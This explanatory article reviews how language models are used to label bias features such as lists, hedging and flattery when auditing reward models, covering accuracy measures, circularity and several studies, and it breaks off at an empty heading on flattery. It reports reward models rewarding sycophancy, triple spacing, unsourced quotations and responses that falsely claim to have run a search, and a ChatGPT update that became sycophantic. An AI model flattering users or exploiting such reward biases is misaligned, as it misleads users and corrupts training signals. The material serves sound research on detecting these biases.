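# Using language models to label bias features in reward model audits: reliability and circularity

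## Why a search for reward model biases needs feature labels

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a user's request and a response and returns one number, the reward, as an estimate of how good the response is. Developers train it on preference data, which records how a person, or sometimes another model, picked the better of two responses to the same request. They then train a language model to produce responses that score highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They can also use the scores to pick the best of several candidate responses or to filter training data.

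Most reward models use a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) gives the probability that response A is chosen over response B to the same request as σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is a response's score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when A scores one point higher, and about 88% when A scores two points higher. Training adjusts the model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. The formula doesn't distinguish the reason for a choice from features that merely accompany it. If the better answers in the data also tend to have bullet points, the model can fit the data partly by rewarding bullet points.

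A small amount of bad data can bias a reward model. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) added false comparisons to a clean training set. Some of these, making up 1.4% of all pairs, wrongly marked a list-formatted response as better. A standard reward model trained on the mixture favoured the list version in 92.5% of test comparisons.

### What counts as a bias

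A reward model has a bias when it consistently rewards a property that does not make a response better. That property, described in words, is a bias feature. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) presents a pipeline that proposes and tests candidate features automatically, and defines bias precisely enough to compute. The definition uses counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of a response that differ only in the feature. The feature is a bias if the version that has it earns a higher reward on average, but a preference judge picks that version less than half the time. A preference judge is a language model asked which of two responses is better, usually as a stand-in for people.

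List formatting, meaning bullets or numbered points, is the simplest of the three running examples here. It is a suspected bias where prose would have been enough. How much a reward model rewards lists can depend heavily on the kind of request. Wang and colleagues tested Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open-weight reward model, and found a strong preference for lists when users asked for how-to guides but none across a broad mixture of prompts.

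Hedging is wording that signals uncertainty, such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) added that phrase to right and wrong answers and scored the results with five reward models. All five preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same answer with it. Adding the hedge to the right answer reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average.

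Flattery is praise of the user, or agreement beyond what the facts support. Researchers usually call both sycophancy. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reply to a question about the health benefits of exercise that opens "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" To test agreement, Fein and colleagues took questions on which a reward model already ranked the right answer highest and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward model then ranked the suggested answer above the right one in about 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model.

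Rewards of this kind can affect publicly released models. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment, in *expanding on sycophancy*, was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

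### From a suspicion to a comparison

To find out whether a reward model over-rewards flattery, an auditor has to know which responses contain flattery. Some features are trivial to identify. OpenAI traced its models' odd habit of mentioning goblins to a reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, the company's audit compared the rewards for outputs to the same problem with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin", and the outputs with those words scored higher in 76.2% of datasets. A word search can sort outputs into those two groups. Code can detect other surface features too. The work on inference-time intervention measures length in characters and counts line breaks to detect a preference for many paragraphs.

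Hedging and flattery are harder to identify with a word list. "May" can express doubt or give permission. "Great question" is probably flattery, but "that is a sensible worry, given your family history" might be flattery, reassurance or a plain medical judgement, and a reader can tell which only from the context.

Methods that test for a fixed list of biases can prepare a measurement for each one in advance. *BiasReducer* (2026), for example, works from predefined attributes such as length and confidence. A search for unknown biases can't do this, because it produces new written descriptions of features, and a feature like "prestigious language" has no ready-made detector. *RewardExplainer* (2026) started from 50 pairs of responses scored by one reward model and ended with six suspected mechanisms, including redundant elaboration, polished or prestigious language, and quantified uncertainty.

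People could read the responses and decide whether each feature is present, but the number of decisions grows quickly. Wang and colleagues compared several configurations of their search, each of which tested 320 candidate features. Labelling 1,000 responses for 320 features takes 320,000 yes-or-no decisions, and most of the candidates will turn out to be worthless. So auditors use a language model instead, here called the annotator. The annotator receives a response and a description of the feature. Its answer, usually yes or no, is called a presence label.

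### Presence, reward and preference

Suppose a response opens with "What a thoughtful question!" An auditor can ask whether the response contains flattery, whether the reward model scores it higher than the same response without the opening, and whether people prefer it with the opening or without. The annotator answers only the first question. Auditors can answer the second by comparing the reward model's scores for the two versions. For the third, they need human judgements, a preference judge, or some outside standard such as whether the answer is correct.

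Bharadwaj and colleagues measured all three, and their results show how much the answers can differ. For presence, they asked the language model GPT-4o whether each response in the training data was formatted as a list. For reward, they built counterfactual pairs and recorded how often models favoured the version with more of the feature. Models favoured the more structured version 89.5% of the time. For preference, they collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature and took the majority.

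Lists had the largest reward figure, but length was the clearer bias. Reward models favoured the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people favoured it in only 33.7%. On structure, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of cases, because people mostly picked the structured version too. An auditor who looked only at whether a feature was present and how much the model rewarded it would have ranked these two biases in the wrong order.

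Comparing a reward model's preferences with people's can miss a bias towards flattery. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured agreeable responses about as often as people did, so the comparison with human votes showed no excess preference for them. Siding with a user's wrong answer is still a fault when responses are judged on correctness, as in the test by Fein and colleagues. Using language models in place of human judges adds another problem, because those that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as evaluators chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, against roughly 50% for people.

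Hedging shows especially clearly why a presence label should not include a judgment of quality. Fein and colleagues propose that a sound reward model would rank a direct correct answer at or above a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer last. Whether a hedge helps therefore depends on whether the answer is correct, but an annotator can label the hedge as present without knowing that.

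It takes care to keep the question of what a text contains separate from the question of which text people preferred. The prompt that Bharadwaj and colleagues gave GPT-4o headed the two texts "Chosen Response" and "Rejected Response", which revealed the human preference before GPT-4o labeled their features. This probably matters little for lists. The prompts for jargon and vagueness used the same headings, and those labels are easier to bias because they depend more on judgment.

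### How to measure an annotator's accuracy

Medicine's long-standing terms for yes-or-no tests apply to presence labels almost unchanged. An annotator's sensitivity is the share of responses with the feature that it labels yes, and its specificity is the share of responses without the feature that it labels no. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) defines both terms the same way for medical tests, with people in place of responses and a condition in place of the feature. Prevalence is the share of responses that truly have the feature. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies sensitivity and specificity to language models that mark answers as correct or incorrect, with human labels as the reference.

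Take 1,000 responses, of which 5% contain flattery, and an annotator with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. Of the 50 flattering responses it should catch 45. Of the other 950 it should wrongly flag 5%, or 47.5. (These are expected counts, averages over many such batches, hence the half.)

| | Flattery present | Flattery absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator answers yes | 45 | 47.5 | 92.5 |
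| Annotator answers no | 5 | 902.5 | 907.5 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The annotator is right on 947.5 responses out of 1,000, an accuracy of about 95%. But only 45 of its 92.5 yes labels are correct, a positive predictive value of 49%. About half of the responses labeled as flattery therefore contain none, and this error affects any comparison of rewards that uses the labels. Monaghan and colleagues explain that positive predictive value falls when a condition is rare because a test's sensitivity and specificity stay roughly fixed while more of the positives come from the healthy majority. If half of the responses contained flattery, 450 of the same annotator's 475 yes labels would be correct, or 95%, even though its overall accuracy would fall to 92.5%.

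A prevalence of 5% is plausible. Wang and colleagues reported how often 17 bias features occurred in ordinary responses before any rewriting, and ten of the features appeared in fewer than 6% of responses. But the language model GPT-5-mini assigned the presence labels used to calculate those rates, and an annotator with a specificity of 0.95 would report a rate of about 5% for a feature that no response had.

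Accuracy is also a poor guide here because a program that answered no to everything would score 95% on the 1,000 responses, slightly better than the annotator, without finding a single case of flattery. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives the formula as κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected if each labeller kept its own rate of yes and no but assigned labels at random. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

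In the table, p_o is 0.9475. The true labels are yes 5% of the time and the annotator's labels are yes 9.25% of the time, so p_e is 0.05 × 0.0925 + 0.95 × 0.9075, or about 0.867. Kappa is about 0.61. The program that always answers no gets a kappa of 0.

Kappa also has a weakness, because it changes with prevalence even when the labellers' accuracy doesn't. If half of the 1,000 responses contained flattery, the same annotator would reach a kappa of 0.85. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from veterinary medicine. Two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 dogs' left eyes (88%), but kappa was only 0.18 because nearly all the eyes passed. Rearranging the data to make passes and failures about equally common raised kappa to 0.77, with agreement still at 88%. This dependence on prevalence makes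 verbal grades for kappa, such as "slight" or "almost perfect", somewhat arbitrary, and a kappa for a rare feature means little unless the prevalence is reported too.

### Circularity

Filling in any cell of the table requires knowing which responses truly contain flattery. That knowledge must come from gold labels, which are presence labels, produced by careful human annotation or by code, that auditors treat as the reference. If a language model supplies the reference instead, the check can become circular, meaning that its outcome depends on the thing being tested. In an extreme case, an annotator graded against its own earlier answers would reach a sensitivity and specificity of 1 by repeating them, however wrong they were.

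Reward model audits can become circular when one model has several roles. In part of the work by Wang and colleagues, for instance, GPT-5-mini wrote the flattering version of a response and then confirmed that the flattery was there. Circularity can also come from an annotator that shares biases or lineage with the reward model. Lineage here means common ancestry through base weights, training data or text that one model produced for the other. Such an annotator tends to miss the same wording that the reward model scores too highly.

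## From a written hypothesis to a yes or no label

Wang and colleagues' search of Skywork-V2-8B starts from ordinary responses and ends with 17 suspected bias features, each described in a line or two. Language models carry out almost every step in between. They write the users' requests, propose the features, edit responses to add them, and provide preference judgments in place of humans. Only a few steps use presence labels, but the meaning of the final numbers depends on them.

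### How the search works

Wang and colleagues wrote 20 topics by hand, such as requests for a how-to guide or for affirmation of a conspiracy theory. One language model generated situations within each topic, and another wrote requests that users might send in those situations. Six open-weight models, from Llama 3.2 1B to Qwen 2.5 72B, answered the requests, and Skywork-V2-8B scored the answers.

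Next, a language model received several scored answers to the same request and listed features that separated the high-scoring answers from the low-scoring ones. To make the model look for faults, Wang and colleagues reversed the scores in this prompt so that the answers with the highest rewards appeared to be the worst. They also left out any mention of reward model bias, because mentioning it might have led the model to just list biases described in its training data.

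The next step is to test each proposed feature. A rewriter receives a response and a description of the feature, and is told to add the feature with the smallest possible edit while keeping the length, style and tone roughly the same. The reward model scores the versions with and without the feature. The average gain in score from adding the feature, over many pairs, is the bias strength, R(A), where A is the feature. The preference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the same two versions. Its win rate, J(A), is the share of pairs in which it picks the version with the feature, counting a tie as half. A bias has R(A) above 0 and J(A) below 0.5.

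The main search ran for five rounds. Each round discarded candidates with low reward gains or high win rates and kept those with the best combinations of the two. A language model then wrote four variations of each remaining candidate for the next round. The most surprising result began with a typo in one of the sampled responses, which led to the candidate "Contains minor spelling or typographical errors". Typos lowered the reward by 0.40 on average. A variation on repeated words lowered it further, but the next, on extra spacing, raised it by 0.91, and the search ended at "Triple spaces between words". In the final test, on questions about politics, triple spacing raised the reward by 1.0 to 1.3 points, and the judge preferred it in only 2% of pairs. The effect depends heavily on the topic. Triple spacing raised the reward by 2.37 points in answers about conspiracy theories and lowered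 it by 3.68 in workplace emails.

During the search, only GPT-5-mini rewrote responses. Wang and colleagues added Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast for validation, because a single model may consistently make other changes along with the intended one. If it makes a response warmer whenever it adds a disclaimer, for example, some of the gain in reward may come from the warmth. A gain that appears with three models from three companies is harder to explain this way. Candidates had to pass statistical tests on new requests. The researchers then removed near-duplicates and features that people might not mind, which left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics.

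The last test used requests held out from the search. Wang and colleagues required evidence from at least two of the three rewriters, so they took the middle of the three p-values, doubled it, corrected for the number of candidates and required a result below 0.01. Ten of the 17 features passed for both the reward model and the judge. Three more reliably raised the reward, but the judge didn't reliably disfavor them. One of these was ending with "Hope this helps!", on which the judge's verdicts were evenly split. The judge reliably disfavored two other features that didn't reliably raise the reward, and the remaining two failed on both counts.

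The two-out-of-three rule lets some mixed results through. One feature, encouraging a believer in a conspiracy theory to gather evidence, passed with gains of 1.73 and 2.08 with two rewriters, even though the gain with Grok was −0.17.

Wang and colleagues presented the work at ICML 2026 with the same abstract as the February preprint. A new summary for general readers lists unnecessary spaces, unsupported quotes, made-up details and misleading wording as examples of what the method found.

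### Two definitions of bias strength

Wang and colleagues give two definitions of bias strength, and labelling errors affect them very differently. The one they use is an average over counterfactual pairs:

R(A) = E[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)]

Here x is a request, y₁ is the version of a response with the feature, y₀ is the version without it, r is the reward, and E is the average over requests and pairs. A convenient name for this is the paired difference. An appendix gives an alternative that needs no rewriting:

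R(A) = Eₓ[E(r(x, y) | A(y) = 1) − E(r(x, y) | A(y) = 0)]

The presence label A(y) of response y is 1 for yes and 0 for no. For each request, the auditor collects ordinary responses and sorts them by label. The group difference is the mean reward of the "yes" group minus that of the "no" group, averaged over requests.

The annotator decides which group each response joins, so every wrong label changes the group difference. Suppose a request has ten responses. Three contain flattery and receive a reward of 6 each, and the other seven receive 4 each. With correct labels, the group difference is 2. If the annotator misses one flattering response and wrongly flags a plain one, the "yes" group averages 5.33 and the "no" group 4.29. Those two wrong labels almost halve the estimated difference, to about 1.05.

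Wang and colleagues call the group difference natural but decided against using it, because responses with a given feature may be too rare to sample. In their own data, an unsourced quotation from a named official appeared in 1.6% of answers to questions about made-up events. A thousand such answers would contain about 16 with the feature, and most requests would have no "yes" group. Ordinary responses also differ in many ways at once. If Qwen 2.5 72B writes more lists than Llama 3.2 1B and also gives better answers, the group difference for lists includes some of the reward for quality.

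The group difference does have two advantages. It is measured on responses that models really produce, and an auditor can reuse the reward model's scores for every new feature. OpenAI's goblin audit made this kind of comparison, using a word search instead of an annotator to label the responses.

An auditor can calculate the paired difference without labels, but needs presence labels for both versions to find out how often they don't differ in whether they contain flattery. This can happen because the rewriter failed to add flattery or because the original already contained it. In either case, the gap between the two rewards is not evidence about the effect of flattery.

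### Whether the rewrites contained the feature

GPT-5-mini supplied these labels for all 17 features. The table below gives eight of them, with the change in reward that Wang and colleagues measured for each rewriter.

| Feature | Present in original responses | Present in rewrites | Reward change: GPT-5-mini / Claude Haiku 4.5 / Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends with "Hope this helps!" | 0.0% | 99.7% | +0.96 / +0.93 / +0.88 |
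| Triple spaces between words | 0.0% | 99.2% | +1.27 / +1.20 / +1.00 |
| Unsourced quotation from a named official or agency | 1.6% | 98.4% | +1.29 / +1.24 / +1.10 |
| Short checklist for reporting the behaviour | 0.0% | 91.8% | +2.07 / +1.77 / +0.58 |
| Technical vocabulary from cognitive psychology | 13.3% | 96.4% | +2.22 / +0.42 / +0.24 |
| Claims to have run a search and reports findings | 14.8% | 96.0% | +2.68 / +0.19 / +0.67 |
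| Affirms that vigilance shows responsible scepticism | 33.1% | 99.9% | +0.24 / +1.05 / +0.39 |
| Long, multi-sentence bullets or paragraphs | 29.7% | 77.3% | +6.37 / +0.27 / +0.99 |

For 16 of the 17 features, GPT-5-mini found the feature in 92% to 100% of the rewrites. The exception was long, multi-sentence bullets, at 77.3%. The rewriters had to write longer bullets while keeping the response about the same length. They may have resolved this conflict differently, because this feature also produced the widest spread in reward across rewriters. GPT-5-mini's rewrites gained 6.37 points, the largest figure for any feature and rewriter, while Claude Haiku's gained 0.27. An auditor using only GPT-5-mini as the rewriter would have reported long bullets as the strongest bias, but with three rewriters the feature failed the test for the reward model.

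The column for original responses matters as much as the one for rewrites, because Wang and colleagues usually used the original response as the version without the feature. They did this to save the money of having the rewriter remove it, and assumed that few originals had it. That assumption is sound for triple spaces, but GPT-5-mini found the vigilance feature in 33.1% of the originals, so both versions had it in about a third of the pairs.

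A rough estimate of the effect starts with the net share of responses that gained the feature, which is its presence in the rewrites minus its presence in the originals. That share is about 67% for vigilance and 48% for long bullets. If a feature adds a fixed amount of reward wherever it appears, and GPT-5-mini's labels are right, the measured gain is only that fraction of the true one. The true effect of praising vigilance would be about 50% larger than the value in the table. Such failures shrink a bias and can hide it, but they don't create one. Other changes made by the rewriter can create one, and a label that records only whether the target feature is present won't reveal them.

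The 77.3% is hard to interpret because the labels themselves may be wrong. The full description contrasts long bullets with "short, punchy lines suited to TikTok pacing". A "no" could mean that the rewriter didn't lengthen the bullets, or that the annotator thought the longer bullets still suited TikTok.

### Yes or no, scores, quotations and code

The simplest presence label is a yes or no about a single response. An auditor can count these labels to get a feature's prevalence, and needs them to calculate the group difference. Their weakness is that the annotator has to decide how much of a feature is enough. One of the 17 features was adding brief explanations in brackets after technical or abstract terms. A rewritten answer about whether an AI has a sense of self contained five of these explanations. An ordinary answer might contain one, and both would be labeled "yes".

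A graded score can preserve this difference. Wang and colleagues used one for another check, in which GPT-5-mini rated each pair from 1 to 10 on whether the rewrite clearly added the feature and changed nothing else. For each of the three rewriters, at least 95% of pairs received a 9 or a 10, so the ten-point scale worked almost like a yes or no. Claude Haiku's rewrites clearly failed most often, with ten pairs (2%) scoring 1. If an annotator's presence scores cluster at the top in the same way, they will give little information about degree, and an auditor who wants to split responses into two groups will still have to choose a cut-off.

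An audit can also require the annotator to quote the words that justify a "yes". Code can then confirm that the words occur in the response, and a person can review the label without reading the rest. A quotation can show that wording is present but not that it affected the reward, which is why *RewardExplainer* keeps a suspected mechanism only if it passes a counterfactual test in both directions. The annotator also has nothing to quote for a "no", or for a "yes" when the feature is an absence, such as "omits pleasantries".

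If the feature is an exact string or pattern, code can label it without judgement, usually with a regular expression (a search pattern for text). Three of the 17 features qualify: the closing "Hope this helps!", a fixed opening sentence about being an unbiased AI, and triple spaces. GPT-5-mini found them in 99.2% to 99.7% of rewrites. A regular expression would have shown whether the rewriter or the annotator failed in the remaining cases. Wang and colleagues did use regular expressions for lists, section headings and openings such as "Sure" when they planted biases to test their search. Regular expressions are imperfect even for lists, since a pattern that matches bullets and numbers will miss five steps set out in a sentence.

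### Which of two responses shows more

Preference data comes in pairs, so researchers looking for biases in it often ask the annotator about pairs too. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) looks for a short list of written principles that would explain a set of human choices. This is the inverse of Constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model uses written principles to judge responses.

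A language model reads one pair of responses at a time, together with the human choice, and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. An annotator then applies every remaining principle to every pair and records whether it favours the first response, favours the second or isn't relevant. The method discards principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs and ranks the rest by the number of human choices they predict correctly minus the number they predict incorrectly.

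Findeis and colleagues looked for biases by generating 400 candidate principles, picking out the suspicious ones by hand and having GPT-4o-mini apply them to about 13,000 pairs from three datasets. Each cell below gives the share of pairs for which GPT-4o-mini judged the principle relevant, then the share of those pairs in which the principle matched the human choice.

| Select the response that… | AlpacaEval (648 pairs) | Chatbot Arena (5,115 pairs) | PRISM (7,490 pairs) |
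|---|---|---|---|
| provides a numbered list format | 12.2%, 73.4% | 45.5%, 62.3% | 17.7%, 71.6% |
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 80.4%, 52.2% | 97.1%, 57.1% | 96.9%, 57.7% |
| presents ambiguous or non-committal language | 0.2%, 100% | 1.3%, 30.4% | 13.0%, 46.8% |

In the row on numbered lists, when GPT-4o-mini labeled one response as having more of a numbered list, people chose that response well over half the time in all three datasets. In the row on length, it labeled 97% of the pairs in Chatbot Arena as containing an overly long response, which seems implausibly high. One response is longer than the other in nearly every pair, and GPT-4o-mini seems to have labeled which one was longer instead of whether either was too long. A label that compares two responses can therefore lose the difference between having a feature and merely having more of it.

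Non-committal language, the feature closest to hedging, matched the human choice 100% of the time on AlpacaEval, but that figure is based on a single pair (0.2% of 648).

Comparing two responses spares the annotator from deciding how much flattery counts as flattery. It also suits reward models, which also learn from comparisons. But the labels don't show how common flattery is. The correct label is "not relevant" both when the responses are equally flattering and when neither is flattering, so an auditor can't recover the group difference from these labels.

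Findeis and colleagues test their labels indirectly, by checking whether the selected principles help a language model reproduce human choices. They also built small datasets from known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs. On one such dataset, a model using the selected principles matched 87% of the choices. When they skipped the labelling and picked principles at random, the figure fell to 52%, about the same as guessing. The labels must therefore carry enough information to separate useful principles from useless ones. However, this test doesn't show the error rate for any one feature, since a principle about lists could be selected even if many of its labels were wrong.

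The annotator also judges several principles in one prompt to save money, so one answer might influence the next. Findeis and colleagues hypothesize that this effect is weaker for comparisons than for other labels. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) builds on the method to measure personality traits in models and preference data, and its developers have published their AI annotators' labels.

### Features that begin as numbers

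All the methods described so far start with a description and then look for the feature. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead first find a numerical pattern in preference data and then ask a language model to describe it.

An embedding model turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Movva and colleagues subtract one response's list from the other's to represent how the two differ. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to re-express this difference using 32 features, which don't have names yet. Only about four features are active for a typical pair. A feature's value is positive if the first response shows more of it and negative if the second does.

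To name an autoencoder feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs of responses in which the feature has a large value and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". It does this five times, with different pairs. GPT-5-mini then reads each description and labels 300 other pairs with +1 if the first response shows more of the feature, −1 if the second does, and 0 if neither does. A description's fidelity is the correlation between these labels and the autoencoder's values for the feature. Movva and colleagues keep the description with the highest fidelity if its correlation is statistically significant after correcting for the number of features.

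Fidelity averaged 0.33 across seven datasets, and about 20 of the 32 features passed in a typical dataset. Simpler ways of finding patterns in the embeddings averaged only 0.20 and 0.13. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* studied preferences from language models instead of people and likewise found that sparse autoencoders gave more interpretable features than the alternatives.

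A correlation of 0.33 is still low, since it means the labels account for about 11% of the variation in the feature's values. The threshold for passing is even lower, because with 300 pairs and 32 features a correlation of roughly 0.18 is significant. Some shortfall is unavoidable because a label with three possible values can't match a continuous number exactly. Movva and colleagues point out that fidelity also depends on whether the feature has a clear meaning, whether the description captures it, and whether the annotator is reliable. A low correlation could come from a failure in any of the three.

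In the main analysis, an annotator error could give an effect the wrong name but couldn't change its size, because the statistical model that predicts people's choices uses the autoencoder's values, not GPT-5-mini's labels. That model also controls for length. Markdown formatting such as headings, lists and bold text raised a response's predicted win rate by 19 percentage points on LMArena, the site formerly called Chatbot Arena. Uncertain or evasive answers lowered it by 14 points in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset.

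That protection disappears when Movva and colleagues compare datasets. Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so to get a common measure they had GPT-5-mini label 10,000 pairs per dataset for a chosen set of features. They used these labels directly in the statistical model. They found that flippant jokes help a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. If GPT-5-mini recognises jokes better in Reddit comments than in chatbot transcripts, part of that difference could come from the labelling.

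Movva and colleagues also ran Inverse Constitutional AI on five of their datasets and took ten features per dataset from each method. Of the 50 features from their own method, 43 helped to predict human choices, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. The Inverse Constitutional AI features tended to be broad. One was whether a response answers "with creativity and clarity", which an annotator would struggle to label consistently. None of the ten it produced for LMArena covered Markdown formatting, though the larger search by Findeis and colleagues had found a feature for numbered lists in data from the same site.

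Two further checks used human judgement. Some contributors to one dataset had explained their choices in writing. GPT-5 judged that 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the four features active for that pair, compared with 33% for four inactive features picked at random. Movva and colleagues also asked three outside machine-learning researchers to rate 47 of the descriptions. For each description, a majority said it was clear enough for them to decide easily whether a response had the feature. The researchers didn't then label responses themselves, so their ratings don't show how often GPT-5-mini would have agreed with them.

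## How accurately language models detect formatting, hedging and flattery

To measure how accurately a language model labels features, auditors must compare its labels with those that people or code gave the same responses. Researchers have done this for only a few kinds of feature. Models do well on features that a reader can point to in the text and much worse on those that depend on interpretation.

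### Formatting and other countable features

*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) is a benchmark of how well language models follow detailed instructions. It uses code to check constraints on formatting, vocabulary and syntax, and GPT-4o-mini to judge semantic, business and legal constraints. Two experts also judged 250 of the responses GPT-4o-mini had assessed, and GPT-4o-mini's agreement with them was 0.82.

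Language models can also judge countable constraints, but less reliably than a correct program. On IFEval, a benchmark whose constraints code can verify, the accuracy of model-applied rubrics has ranged from 0.81 to 0.91. Models probably struggle with single letters, exact counts and small differences in spacing. They process text as tokens, chunks that often span several letters, so they have to infer what a program can count directly.

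*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) includes a test case of this sort. The instruction asks for two grammatical sentences without the letter "e". The response meets the other requirements, but its last sentence, "A fox hops near a lone tree", contains the letter four times. An annotator reading for meaning could easily miss this.

The benchmark has 653 such constraints, which human annotators labelled "yes", "partial" or "no". Three people labelled a shared tenth of the instances and agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two labellers) of 0.88. Lee, Koh and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that a model with strong overall results could still be unreliable on the rarer "partial" and "no" cases. Since 555 of the 653 correct labels are "yes", a program that always answered "yes" would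 score 85%. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of constraints in long conversations, avoids this problem by scoring its candidate judges separately on responses that satisfy a constraint and responses that violate it. An auditor needs the same split to measure sensitivity and specificity.

GPT-5-mini had little trouble detecting the triple spaces in Wang and colleagues' audit, but that feature runs through a whole response. A single doubled space, or one changed word in a long required phrase, gives a model much less to detect.

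Labels produced by code can also be wrong, so they need checking before they can serve as gold labels. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes an audit of the programs behind a benchmark with 36 constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 re-examined samples of responses that the code had marked as narrowly failing, and the researchers checked every disagreement by hand. They found four recurring faults. One program read the first answer tag in a response instead of the last, which caused errors whenever a model quoted its instructions before answering. That fault alone affected at least 7,581 scored results. Another program, which split text into sentences, mishandled tables and structured data.

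The audit covered only near misses, so it could not find responses that the code had wrongly passed. Still, faults in code are easier to fix than a language model's errors, because a programmer can find the line responsible, correct it and relabel every response.

### Hedging words and hedged responses

No such program exists for hedging, so its labels depend on a reader's judgement. *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (Paige, Soubki and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could identify hedges in transcripts of people retelling a Roadrunner cartoon from memory. The hedges included "kind of", "I guess", "or something" and some uses of "like" and "just". One researcher marked the hedges in 5,508 lines of speech, and a trained assistant independently marked a tenth of the transcripts. Their word-by-word agreement had a kappa of 0.985.

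The researchers gave GPT-4o and a small Llama 3 model written instructions. For comparison, they trained BERT, a much smaller and older language model, on four-fifths of the corpus and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every line had been tested once. They reported precision (positive predictive value), recall (sensitivity) and F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only when both are high.

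| Model | Preparation | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Trained on the corpus | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | Instructions and three fixed examples | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | Instructions and one random example | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3 8B | Instructions and three fixed examples | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

Part of the gap between BERT and GPT-4o in Paige and colleagues' hedge-detection tests reflects knowledge of the team's coding rules. In a sample of 100 errors by the best GPT-4o set-up, 66 were words it had wrongly marked as hedges, and 37 of those were fillers such as "uh". The researchers did not count fillers as hedges, although they acknowledged that fillers can work as hedges. BERT learned this rule from thousands of labelled lines, whereas GPT-4o had only a short prompt. The error analysis therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the researchers'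 own, which was that even very large models could not reliably recognise hedges.

The human labels also contained errors, which accounted for 34 of 100 sampled disagreements between BERT and the reference. Correcting the labels raised BERT's F1 to 0.925 and the best GPT-4o score to 0.721. Two people had applied the labeling rules almost identically (kappa = 0.985), but kappa measures agreement and does not detect errors that both people make.

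These results are now mainly of historical interest because GPT-4o is several generations old and the material was transcribed speech, in which "like" is a common hedge. Written chatbot answers rarely use "like" this way and don't contain "uh". More recent studies also differ in measuring whether a whole response is hedged.

A small error rate on individual words can make labels for whole responses unreliable. Hedges make up about 4% of the words in the corpus. If the reported scores apply word by word, the best GPT-4o set-up wrongly marked about 2.4% of the other words as hedges, or about 1% if fillers are left out. An annotator with a 1% error rate, independent across words, would mark at least one word in about 95% of 300-word responses that contain no hedges. A rule that labels a response as hedged if any word is marked would therefore apply that label to nearly every response of that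 length.

*Hedging and Non-Affirmation* (2025) labels whole responses to questions about human rights and defines hedging as mentioning opposing perspectives. Two of its authors rated 280 responses from seven models, then used their ratings to write a prompt for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With that prompt, the model matched the human ratings more than 90% of the time, but its accuracy on new responses could be lower because the researchers fitted the prompt to the same ratings. Two rating models also agreed with each other more than 87% of the time, which shows that the labels were consistent but not that they were correct.

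*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measures what it calls indirect language, which is closer to softened advice. The labeling prompt gives "Here are some steps you can consider" as an example of indirect language and "Here's how to proceed" as an example without it. On 150 responses to requests for personal advice, GPT-4o matched the majority of three human annotators 83% of the time, with a kappa of 0.65.

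None of these figures measures how well a model would detect "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", the phrase that Fein and colleagues used to test reward models. "Hedging" can mean expressing doubt in this way, but it can also mean presenting both sides of a human rights question, which requires no tentative words, or offering "steps you can consider", which need not express doubt about any fact. An auditor who finds a reward for "hedging" has to decide which meaning the annotator should look for, and then check how accurately the annotator detects it.

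### Flattery and siding with the user

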